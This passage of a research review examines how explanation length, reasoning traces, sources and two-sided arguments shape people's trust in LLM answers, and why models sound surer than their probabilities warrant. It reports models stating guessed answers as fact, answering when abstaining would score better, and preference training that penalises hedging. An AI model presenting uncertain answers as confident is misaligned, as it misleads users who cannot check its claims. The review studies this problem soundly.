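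An experiment with GPT-5.4 comes closer to adding words without adding reasons. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave 407 people an expert recommendation about the budget for a fictional flood barrier, then had them talk to an assistant that argued against the experts. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but with some participants it also mentioned their work, studies or hobbies and drew analogies from them. This made its answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget.

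The longer answers were not more persuasive overall. When the assistant's tone was neutral, people's confidence in the experts fell by 11.5 points after the shorter answers and by only 4.4 after the longer ones. Length did not predict the change in confidence in the researchers' statistical model, nor did it correlate with the change within any group. However, the group averages ranged only from about 97 to 119 words, a much smaller difference than between the 34 and 115 words in Experiment 2. The extra words also changed the style of the answers, and people rated their confidence in the experts rather than the chance that an answer was correct. The study is therefore weak evidence that length has no effect, but it makes it less likely that just any extra text will persuade people.

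Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of lengths in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. People taking a quiz chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn money by persuading them, and the persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14. Quiz takers followed Claude more often than they followed the human persuaders, and the gap was larger for wrong answers (46% against 35%) than for right ones (89% against 85%).

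It is unclear whether Claude's advantage came partly from writing more. On its own, word count predicted how often people followed the persuader (p = .038), but it was no longer a reliable predictor (p = .123) once the analysis included tone and several kinds of wording. One of these, words of extreme certainty such as "completely" and "totally", remained a clear predictor. With these additions, the estimated part of Claude's advantage attributed to word count fell only from 6.5 to 4.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3. Length may therefore have had an effect, but the data can't establish one because lengths weren't assigned at random.

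### When more confidence is a mistake

In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the AI was always right about factual claims, and the share of participants on the correct side rose from 63% to 80% after they read its responses. If the AI had been wrong, the same readiness to change their minds would have made participants less accurate. The experiment therefore could not show whether detail helps people tell correct responses from incorrect ones.

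Calibration depends on accuracy in the same way. Suppose Dana is 70% confident in every answer with a short explanation and 80% confident in every answer with a long one.

| Share of answers that are correct | Dana's error, short explanations | Dana's error, long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 15 points too high | 25 points too high |
| 90% | 20 points too low | 10 points too low |

Longer explanations make readers more confident in a model's answers. This widens the calibration gap if readers already overestimate the model, as they did with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, but narrows it if they underestimate the model, which is quite possible with a current model on easy questions.

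Length doesn't affect discrimination if every explanation is equally long, because it raises all the ratings together and leaves AUC unchanged. It lowers AUC when some explanations are longer than others for reasons unrelated to correctness, and readers rate those answers higher. For readers with an AUC of .59 whose ratings for right and for wrong answers each follow a bell curve, AUC falls to about .56 if variation in length doubles the variance of each set of ratings. Making explanations more uniform in length might therefore prevent some errors of judgement, even if it gave readers no new information.

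### Is there a best length for catching errors?

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* that people caught the most errors in outputs of medium length. They showed 24 professionals GPT-5's answers to 15 questions from a critical thinking test and asked whether each answer was correct. Eight were correct, and the researchers had planted errors in the other seven. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, with a median of 70. The researchers sorted them into thirds by word count rather than assigning the lengths.

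The table shows the shares their statistical model estimated, with 95% intervals for the wrong answers. The AUC column is calculated from those shares, since for yes-or-no judgements the AUC is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected.

| Length | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 25% (13–42%) | .48 |
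| Medium | 81% | 54% (36–71%) | .68 |
| Long | 80% | 31% (17–49%) | .55 |

The evidence for this apparently large difference is thin, mainly because there were only seven wrong answers across the three groups. One especially obvious mistake in the medium group could account for much of the result. The intervals for wrong answers also overlap, though that alone does not rule out a real difference. Rough calculations from the intervals give a p-value of about .02 for medium against short and .07 for medium against long.

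The errors were also unusual because Friedman and colleagues changed only the final conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact. A careful reader could notice the mismatch, and several participants did, including one who described "a switch at the end". In Experiment 2, by contrast, the models explained answers they had chosen themselves, and the reasons often supported the wrong answer. Length can help people notice a contradiction, but it may not help them when the whole explanation is consistently wrong.

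Still, the two experiments do not directly conflict. Steyvers and colleagues report AUC for the long explanations and for those without reasons, but not separately for the short ones. Their GPT-3.5 explanations also went from a median of 34 words to 115, with neither median near the 70 or so words at which Friedman and colleagues found the best results. A peak at middle lengths is possible, and testing for it would require many more wrong answers, each written at several lengths.

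### Are longer answers more often right?

In Experiment 2, longer answers could not be correct more often than shorter ones, because the researchers produced a version of each answer at every length. In ordinary use, the model determines the length, and it might write more when its answer is more likely to be correct. If so, trusting longer answers more would be sensible.

Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, compared the lengths of correct and incorrect responses from 34 models to 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. When the models answered without help, the median length was 280 tokens for correct responses and 256 for incorrect ones. When the models first received a report compiled from a radiology reference, the medians were 660 and 668.

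The researchers express the overlap between the two groups as Cliff's delta, $\delta$, which is the chance that a random correct response is longer than a random incorrect one, minus the chance that it is shorter. It converts directly into the AUC that a reader would get by ranking the responses by length alone:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1 + \delta}{2}$$

Without the report, $\delta$ was .04, giving an AUC of .52. With the report, $\delta$ was −.004, giving an AUC of .498. A reader who trusted the longer responses would have done barely better than chance in the first case and no better than chance in the second.

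These figures pool all 34 models, which could hide a pattern within individual models. Each model might write more when it is right, but the pooled figures might not show this if some accurate models write briefly and some weak ones write at length. A person using a single chatbot would see only that model's pattern. The analysis also covers only one field, and it measures the length of the response, not of any separate reasoning trace.

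In some settings, a longer answer indicates that the model is less certain. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) measured the uncertainty of four models as their responses grew longer, in tasks where a few words would do. All four were more uncertain when they wrote more, and their uncertainty rose sharply at around three tokens. When a model was uncertain, its probabilities for the first token were more spread out, and informative tokens no longer stood out. The model then tended to start with something safer, such as repeating the question, and had to keep writing to finish the sentence. Readers who took the extra words as a sign of knowledge would have trusted these models most when their internal confidence was lowest.

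## Do reasoning traces, sources or counterarguments help people spot wrong answers?

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at judging answers, though what an explanation contains may matter more than its length. A link lets a reader check a claim, an argument against the answer may expose a weakness, and a reasoning trace may show where a model went wrong. Of the three, sources have the best evidence of helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. People shown arguments on both sides reject more wrong answers than people shown one-sided explanations, but they also reject more right ones. The evidence on reasoning traces is mixed.

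### Five ways to present an exam answer

The experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers recruited high-school graduates, who would understand the terms but could rarely solve the problems. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. Participants earned a bonus of 25 cents for every correct judgement.

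The researchers put 25 people in each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of it by GPT-4o-mini, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the explanations and arguments after R1 had answered. The AUC column is calculated from the other two columns.

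| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | .531 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | .580 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | .605 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | .575 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | .604 |

The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is right. They also conclude that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

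The figures for traces don't fit this conclusion. People who saw traces accepted about 15 percentage points more of the correct answers than people who saw answers alone, and no more of the wrong ones. They judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as the group with two-sided explanations, against 53.8% for the group with answers alone. "False trust", which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was also lower with traces (41.9%) than with answers alone (47.3%). Two-sided explanations made people more cautious, so that group accepted the fewest wrong answers, but it also accepted fewer correct answers than the trace group. These two effects cancel out when half the answers are wrong.

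All these differences are uncertain. Each group made about 200 judgements, so the difference in accuracy between two groups has a standard error of about 5 points. The 6.6-point advantage of traces over answers alone could be due to chance, and so could the result for two-sided explanations. The researchers report no significance tests.

Their breakdown by familiarity makes traces look somewhat better. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. On problems people said they knew immediately, the group shown only answers judged 80% of the answers correctly. On the other problems, that group judged only about 47% correctly, no better than guessing, while the group shown traces and the group shown two-sided explanations each judged about 60% correctly. The 13-point difference is a little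 over two standard errors, but it is one of many possible comparisons, so it is only weak evidence that traces gave useful information to people who did not already know the solution.

Traces might help because they show where a model has difficulty. In one trace the researchers print, R1 stops several times to check whether a rule about integrals applies. Readers could take many such checks as a sign of trouble, although the experiment did not test this. A summary leaves most of them out, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users summaries, according to the same researchers.

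Participants judged answers less accurately when they said the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They accepted 87% of these answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said the trace had not helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

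### Larger studies of traces

Two larger experiments found drawbacks to showing a model's reasoning. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten reasoning problems like those in the American law school admission test. Participants saw an AI's answer alone, after a full reasoning trace, or beside a summary of the trace. Summaries made people trust the AI and enjoy using it more, but did not improve their performance. Full traces from a verbose open-weight model lowered performance. People in all three conditions greatly overestimated how well they had done.

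The other experiment, reported in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), had 752 people act as hiring managers and screen résumés with an AI adviser that showed no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. Seeing the reasoning increased their trust but led them to use less of the knowledge that only they had.

Both experiments measured something different from the one with exam answers. A person solving a problem with an AI's help can do worse because the trace takes up time and attention, even if it contains useful clues about the answer. Still, the results make it unlikely that traces are a reliable aid, because they increased trust in both experiments with no measured improvement in performance to justify it.

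### Arguments on both sides

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested two-sided explanations earlier, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, which other people had written from Wikipedia and aimed to make hard to check. The participants were in five groups of 16. One group received no help, and the other four received either a one-sided explanation from GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5's arguments for and against the claim, ten Wikipedia passages, or the passages together with the one-sided explanation.

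The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly, depending on whether the verdict in GPT-3.5's one-sided explanation was right.

| Help given | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 61% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 64.5% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 66.5% |
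| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 65% |

One-sided explanations helped a great deal when they were right and did harm when they were wrong. Readers of these explanations were in effect accepting or rejecting GPT-3.5's verdict, so their average accuracy of 61% is equivalent to an AUC of .61, close to the .59 to .60 that Steyvers and colleagues found with default explanations. Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided explanations raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims GPT-3.5 got wrong and lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims it got right. Both differences were statistically significant.

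Whether two-sided explanations help overall depends on how often the model is right. If it is right with probability $p$, and people behave as in the table, their overall accuracy is $0.87p + 0.35(1-p)$ with one-sided explanations and $0.73p + 0.56(1-p)$ with two-sided ones. The two are equal at $p = 0.6$. Two-sided explanations give better results when the model is less accurate than that, so an experiment in which half the answers are wrong favors them. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they reduce people's accuracy from about 84% to 72%. These figures are only illustrative, because people might respond differently to a model that is rarely wrong.

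Counterarguments can inform readers only if the false side is harder to argue. Participants' comments suggest that they based 42% of judgements with two-sided explanations on which side seemed stronger. In another 27%, both sides reached the same conclusion, sometimes because GPT-3.5 did not argue for its assigned side. For a false claim about "the only verified original sled prop" from the film *Citizen Kane*, it wrote in both explanations that there was more than one. A newer model might not reveal that a claim is false in this way. Even GPT-3.5 could invent support, as when it wrote that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers, although he ranked fifth.

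The counterarguments to exam answers contained a subtler clue. In its counterargument to a correct solution of an integral, DeepSeek-V3 listed mistakes someone could make, such as getting −1 where the right value was 1, but identified none in the solution itself. A reader who noticed that all the objections were hypothetical had some reason to accept the answer.

### Sources

The strongest evidence about sources comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI that was right half the time. Each answer appeared with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. ChatGPT wrote the explanations for both right and wrong answers, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, supplied the links. Participants could open the links but were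 asked not to search for anything else.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | .445 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | .477 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | .526 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | .515 |

An AUC below .5 results from the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half the participants in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible than the right one, even before Theta offered it. The differences between rows are more informative than the values themselves.

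Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant (p = .002). Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7 points. Si and colleagues found something similar when they gave people Wikipedia passages. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people were right 54% of the time with the passages alone and 43% with the passages and an explanation. A fluent explanation may discourage people from working out what the source implies.

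However, most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. This comparison may overstate the benefit, because people who chose to click may already have been more careful or suspicious. Even people who opened a source accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

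Sources have other drawbacks. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people spent about two and a half minutes on each claim with the Wikipedia passages, compared with one minute with an explanation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links also made people more confident in their final answers even when Theta was wrong, from an average of 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. All the links in that experiment were real and relevant. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reviews earlier research and notes that users tend to trust output with references even when the references are fabricated or irrelevant. The benefit that Kim and colleagues found may therefore not apply to a chatbot that cites such sources.

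### Flaws that readers can see

An explanation can also help people spot a wrong answer if it contains a contradiction. Three of the twelve explanations that ChatGPT wrote for Theta's wrong answers did. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so these three answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. But when Si and colleagues' participants said why they had rejected a wrong one-sided explanation, their most common reason (41%) was also that it contradicted itself.

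In one study, people noticed contradictions and invented details in AI reasoning much more often than missing steps. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in the reasoning behind AI judgements about moral situations, each presented in both text and an image. They showed each of 800 participants one piece of reasoning and asked whether it contained a factual or logical error. Participants flagged 69% of the texts with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the texts without a planted error. Missing steps were the most common flaw the researchers found in reasoning that models had written without planted errors.

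People who missed an error in the AI's reasoning agreed almost as much with its moral judgement as people who had read sound reasoning (4.1 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale). Those who spotted an error agreed less (3.3). Moral judgements have no agreed correct answers, so this experiment can't show whether finding flaws made people more accurate.

In simpler tasks, people can find almost all planted errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, logic and factual questions in six formats. With plain step-by-step text, participants located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the error-free texts. With the format they liked most, a plan followed by its execution, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. Each participant checked one problem in each format, so each percentage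 is based on fewer than 50 judgements. The difference in locating errors is probably real, but the difference in false alarms could easily be due to chance. The plain-text results contrast with the modest results on exam problems, where readers often lacked the knowledge to check a step.

People who correctly spot a flaw in an AI's reasoning can still be misled into rejecting a correct answer. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, gave 68 people short factual questions with an AI's answer and either a correct or a flawed rationale. In the example they print, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the West Coast, but the flawed rationale first places Miami in California, then notes that it lies on the Atlantic. Participants accepted 94% of answers with correct rationales and 86% of those with flawed ones.

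Looking for flaws in the reasoning helps people judge answers only if flawed reasoning tends to accompany wrong answers. This link may be weak for reasoning traces. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites work in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer.

### Sounding sure of the reasoning

Sun and colleagues also ended some rationales with a sentence such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question." Participants accepted 96% of answers after a statement of certainty, 91% without a statement and 84% after an expression of doubt. This 12-point gap between certainty and doubt was larger than the 8-point gap between correct and flawed rationales. As in Experiment 2 of Steyvers and colleagues, the statements were unrelated to correctness, so they could not help anyone judge the rationale. When and how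 the rationale appeared made no significant difference, but the 22 or 23 people per format may have been too few to detect one.

In Park and colleagues' experiment, a confident tone barely changed agreement or trust, but it made people report errors less often. They reported an error in 50% of hedged texts, 47% of neutral ones and 41% of confident ones. These averages appear to include texts without planted errors, so part of the drop could come from fewer false alarms, although the effect was greatest for missing steps. A confident tone may make readers less willing to report problems without making them much worse at telling sound reasoning from unsound.

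### Which additions improve discrimination?

The two experiments that recorded acceptance of right and wrong answers can be compared directly. The table shows how much each addition changed AUC and, in percentage points, the share of answers people accepted.

| Addition | Change for correct answers | Change for wrong answers | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation, exam problems | +13.6 | +3.8 | +.05 |
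| One-sided explanation, factual questions | +11.0 | +4.6 | +.03 |
| Reasoning trace, exam problems | +14.6 | −0.2 | +.07 |
| Summary of the trace, exam problems | +5.6 | −3.2 | +.04 |
| Arguments for and against, exam problems | +7.3 | −7.3 | +.07 |
| Sources, factual questions | +6.2 | −10.0 | +.08 |

The changes in AUC have a standard error of about .05 for the exam problems and .025 for the factual questions. Only the gain from sources, at about three standard errors, is clearly larger than chance would produce.

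One-sided explanations are the clearest example of content that mainly makes people accept more answers. In both experiments, people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, and any improvement in telling them apart was too small to establish. Statements of certainty help even less when they are unrelated to correctness. Contradictions probably help people distinguish right from wrong answers when they appear in explanations of the wrong ones, but an explanation with no visible contradiction is weak evidence that the answer is right.

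Two-sided explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers in the exam experiment, and Si and colleagues found the same shift, with significant differences. Because two-sided explanations make people more cautious, they are useful when accepting a wrong answer would be especially harmful. But the evidence that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones is no stronger than the evidence for reasoning traces. An experiment with about 100 people per group instead of 25 would halve the standard error, which would be enough to detect a gain of .07 with either kind of explanation.

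## Why do models sound surer than their probabilities warrant?

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. The three different answers suggest that the model had spread its probability over many dates, yet each reply on its own looks like a recalled fact. The text doesn't show how probable each chosen token was, so a reader can learn of the model's uncertainty only if the model also states it.

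Models seldom express certainty or doubt unprompted. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put exam questions to nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models in 2023. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of the answers expressed certainty or doubt. When the researchers varied the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning, a statement of certainty or both, 20% of answers contained words of certainty and 14% words of doubt. The wording was somewhat informative, but answers with words of certainty were still right only 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with words of doubt and 25% for guessing.

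Of the causes researchers have proposed, training on human preferences has the best evidence. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from models committing to an answer before they explain it, or from tests that reward guessing. Readers also contribute by treating a plain statement as a confident one.

### Training on human preferences

A chatbot starts as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers first fine-tune it on example dialogues. Then people compare pairs of responses and choose the one they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score $R$ that predicts these choices. In the usual setup, the predicted chance that a rater prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is

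$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a) - R(b))}}.$$

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that the reward model scores its responses higher. None of these steps requires anyone to record whether an answer was correct. If raters cannot check the facts and tend to choose the response that sounds better informed, the reward model will learn to score that style highly and the chatbot will learn to write in it.

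To explain their results, Steyvers and colleagues point to research in which people prefer longer and more detailed explanations, and hypothesize that models trained on such preferences become too convincing. Time pressure on raters may add to the effect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists it among the common failures of preference collection, because hurried raters may judge by superficial features.

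Zhou and colleagues looked for the bias at each stage. In four public preference datasets, they counted words expressing certainty or doubt in the responses raters chose and in those they rejected.

| | In chosen responses | In rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Words of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Words of doubt | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Raters penalized expressions of doubt. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with words of certainty. But they did not favor expressions of certainty, which were slightly more common in the responses they rejected. This changes the hypothesis a little, since training on such data would discourage "I'm not sure" without encouraging "I'm certain".

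A reward model trained on these datasets ranked the styles in the same order, but with a much stronger preference. The researchers used it to score replies to questions about capital cities that opened with phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements averaged 4.03, words of certainty 0.82 and words of doubt −1.86. Under the formula above, the difference between plain and doubtful replies implies that raters would prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time, whereas the data showed only a mild preference. The comparison is rough, because the scores are averages for very short replies. But *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also found that reward models exaggerate human tastes, in that case for jargon and vague statements. A slight dislike of hedging among raters could therefore become strong pressure on the chatbot to avoid it.

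Zhou and colleagues found that in the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version fine-tuned on examples used more words of doubt than of certainty, while the version trained on preferences did the opposite. LLaMA-2 showed a similar reversal between its base and chat models. These comparisons can't isolate the cause, since the released versions may differ in other ways. The preference data have a similar weakness, since raters may have rejected hedged responses for being worse on average rather than for hedging.

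In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly attached either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to identical answers. The reward models they tested consistently favored the high score, even on answers that raters had originally rejected. The researchers then trained two small chatbots, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, with ordinary reward models. After this training, the chatbots were generally more accurate, but their stated confidence was worse calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Correcting the reward model's bias before training improved stated confidence on both measures, compared with using the same prompts and the uncorrected reward model. This is good evidence that the reward affects overconfidence. However, the study measured confidence scores that the models gave on request, and the tone of an ordinary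 explanation might respond differently.

Newer reward models still penalize hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, the one Zhou and colleagues had used and four much newer ones. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers and left the rest unchanged. All five models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly, whereas a sensible reward model would score them higher when they were hedged. The models also chose correct answers over incorrect ones less often when the correct answers were hedged, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

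The oldest of the five reward models favored wordy answers, but several newer ones penalized length, probably because their developers had selected the training data to remove the old preference. The newer models sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Preference training may well explain why older chatbots wrote the long explanations that raise readers' confidence, but current training may no longer encourage them. Fein and colleagues did not test whether chatbots trained with these reward models pick up their biases.

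### Commitment to an answer

Steyvers and colleagues also suggest a cause that doesn't depend on raters. A model writes its explanation $e$ after its answer $y$, so it draws the explanation from $p(e \mid x, y)$, where $x$ is the question. If it gives option C a probability of 0.6 and chooses it, the text then contains C but not the 0.6. The model could still infer from the question that C is doubtful. But in its training text, an answer followed by "because" usually leads to reasons for that answer, so the most probable continuation may be a one-sided case for C. The researchers compare this to choice-supportive bias, people's tendency to overrate an option after choosing it and underrate the ones they rejected.

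Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran the closest test so far in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. They measured confidence using P(True), a stated percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers. The table shows the average increase in confidence, in percentage points, when the answer appeared as the model's own.

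| Measure | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Choice of phrase | 26.8 | 22.2 |

Calibration error rose along with confidence, so the extra confidence did not reflect better judgement. The researchers tried all four options for each question, and because only one could be correct, a model's confidence across them should have totalled 100%. Depending on the measure, the total was between 135% and 243% for answers from the user, and between 198% and 315% for the model's own. The open models showed the same bias on questions without options. On grade-school mathematics problems, for example, P(True) was 19.5 points higher for the model's own answers. A tendency to flatter the user would have produced the opposite result.

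The experiment shows that presenting an answer as the model's own raises the model's confidence in it, which is one part of the commitment hypothesis. But in the multiple-choice test the researchers placed every option in the model's reply, including those it would never have chosen, so the model had not committed to these answers in the ordinary sense. The prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" in one condition, "the answer" in the other), which could account for some of the effect. The experiment measured only confidence ratings, so it can't show whether commitment makes an explanation more one-sided.

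The result is also difficult to apply to Experiment 1, where the model's answer came in the prompt, much as in the condition where the user supplies it. A bias towards answers in the model's own reply would probably have had little influence there, but a bias towards any answer already in the text, whoever supplied it, could still have mattered.

A model can evidently explain an answer without sounding sure of it. In Experiment 2, the models had to explain answers fixed in advance, and they still expressed doubt when prompted to. Some went beyond the required phrase and gave reasons for their doubt, adding for instance that "further research may be required to confirm this". That committing to an answer makes models sound surer when they have no such instruction is still a conjecture.

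Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared each open model's token probabilities before and after instruction tuning. The average calibration error on exam questions was .06 for the base models and .19 for the tuned ones. Putting the question in chat format raised it only slightly further, to .22. Training therefore distorts the probabilities as well as the prose, so when a tuned model sounds too sure, its wording may match its internal confidence quite closely. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training is responsible, because instruction tuning usually combines example dialogues with preference training.

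### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues put the blame on how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Students who face such an exam do best to fill in every blank, and so does a model. If it has a probability $p$ of being right and a wrong answer costs $L$ points, the expected score for answering is

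$$p - (1 - p)L,$$

which is better than the zero for abstaining whenever $p > L/(1+L)$. With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough. With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Of ten popular tests that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores responses on a scale and could give partial credit.

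*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how scoring on accuracy alone affects rankings by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

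The researchers also told four leading models of late 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, how abstaining would count. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not enough. With the equivalent of a 3-point penalty, all four scored below zero, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right and they would have done better to answer nothing. With a 9-point penalty, they again scored below zero, which means that fewer than 90% were right.

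This shows that the models answered too readily, but not that the tests made them do so. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by test scores, so the tests probably have some influence, but nobody outside the companies can easily trace it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) notes that the reward functions used to train leading reasoning models are not public.

Incentives to guess are a good explanation for why models answer when they should abstain, but a weaker one for how they word the answers. The formal argument compares answering with abstaining, and a model that answers can still hedge. A multiple-choice test would normally give "I'm not sure, but I think it's C" the same mark as "C". Training that rewards only correctness may have a similar limitation, since the reward is the same whether the model states 50% confidence or 100%. The results in *On the effectiveness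 of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) suggest that such a reward leaves stated confidence far above accuracy. This may be because the reward doesn't correct overconfidence the model already had, rather than because it encourages an assured tone.

### The conventions of conversation

People hedge when they are unsure, but also to be polite, to show respect to someone of higher status, or to avoid blame if they turn out to be wrong. Models learn from text full of such habits. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reproduce them by putting the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different imagined relationships. In a neutral setting, most models expressed their certainty in either words or numbers, or not at all. When answering as a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always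 commented on their certainty, often using both words and numbers. Because the questions were the same, knowledge of the answers can't explain the difference. Models may sound confident partly because they have learned to associate that tone with a helpful assistant.

The examples used in instruction tuning might teach models to sound certain. Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of certainty and doubt in four public datasets, and certainty was more common in three of them. However, many of the expressions were ambiguous, and the counts don't show what models learned from the data. In the GPT-3 family, the version fine-tuned on examples still used more words of doubt than of certainty.

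Readers also bring habits from conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect one another to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the situation requires. A cooperative speaker who is unsure will say so, which means listeners can reasonably assume that someone who names the capital of Palau without qualification knows it. A detailed explanation strengthens that impression. These expectations usually work because sounding sure is risky for people. Research that Ulmer and colleagues review finds that confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they prove wrong, while speakers who hedged keep more of it. A chatbot has no reputation to protect in a conversation, and a reader who can't check its answers may never discover its mistakes.

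To test how people read different wordings, Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people about obscure capital cities. They showed participants only the opening of a reply from a fictional assistant called Marvin, such as "I think it's", without the answer itself. Participants had to choose between relying on Marvin and looking up the answer later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and just as often when it was plain, such as "The answer is". When it expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. At least in this artificial task, readers took the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty.

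Readers can revise this assumption, but slowly. In three further experiments, 25 people each saw 50 questions and learned after every choice whether Marvin had been right. When its wording always matched its accuracy, they chose correctly 97% of the time. In another group, Marvin sounded sure of five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Participants chose correctly in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the remaining 30, although Marvin's wording was reliable again. When Marvin had instead sounded unsure of five correct answers, the figures were 66% and 98%, so misplaced confidence harmed later choices more than misplaced doubt did. Chatbot users rarely get such prompt feedback, so they probably have fewer chances to learn how well a particular model's tone matches its accuracy.

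### How could an experiment separate the causes?

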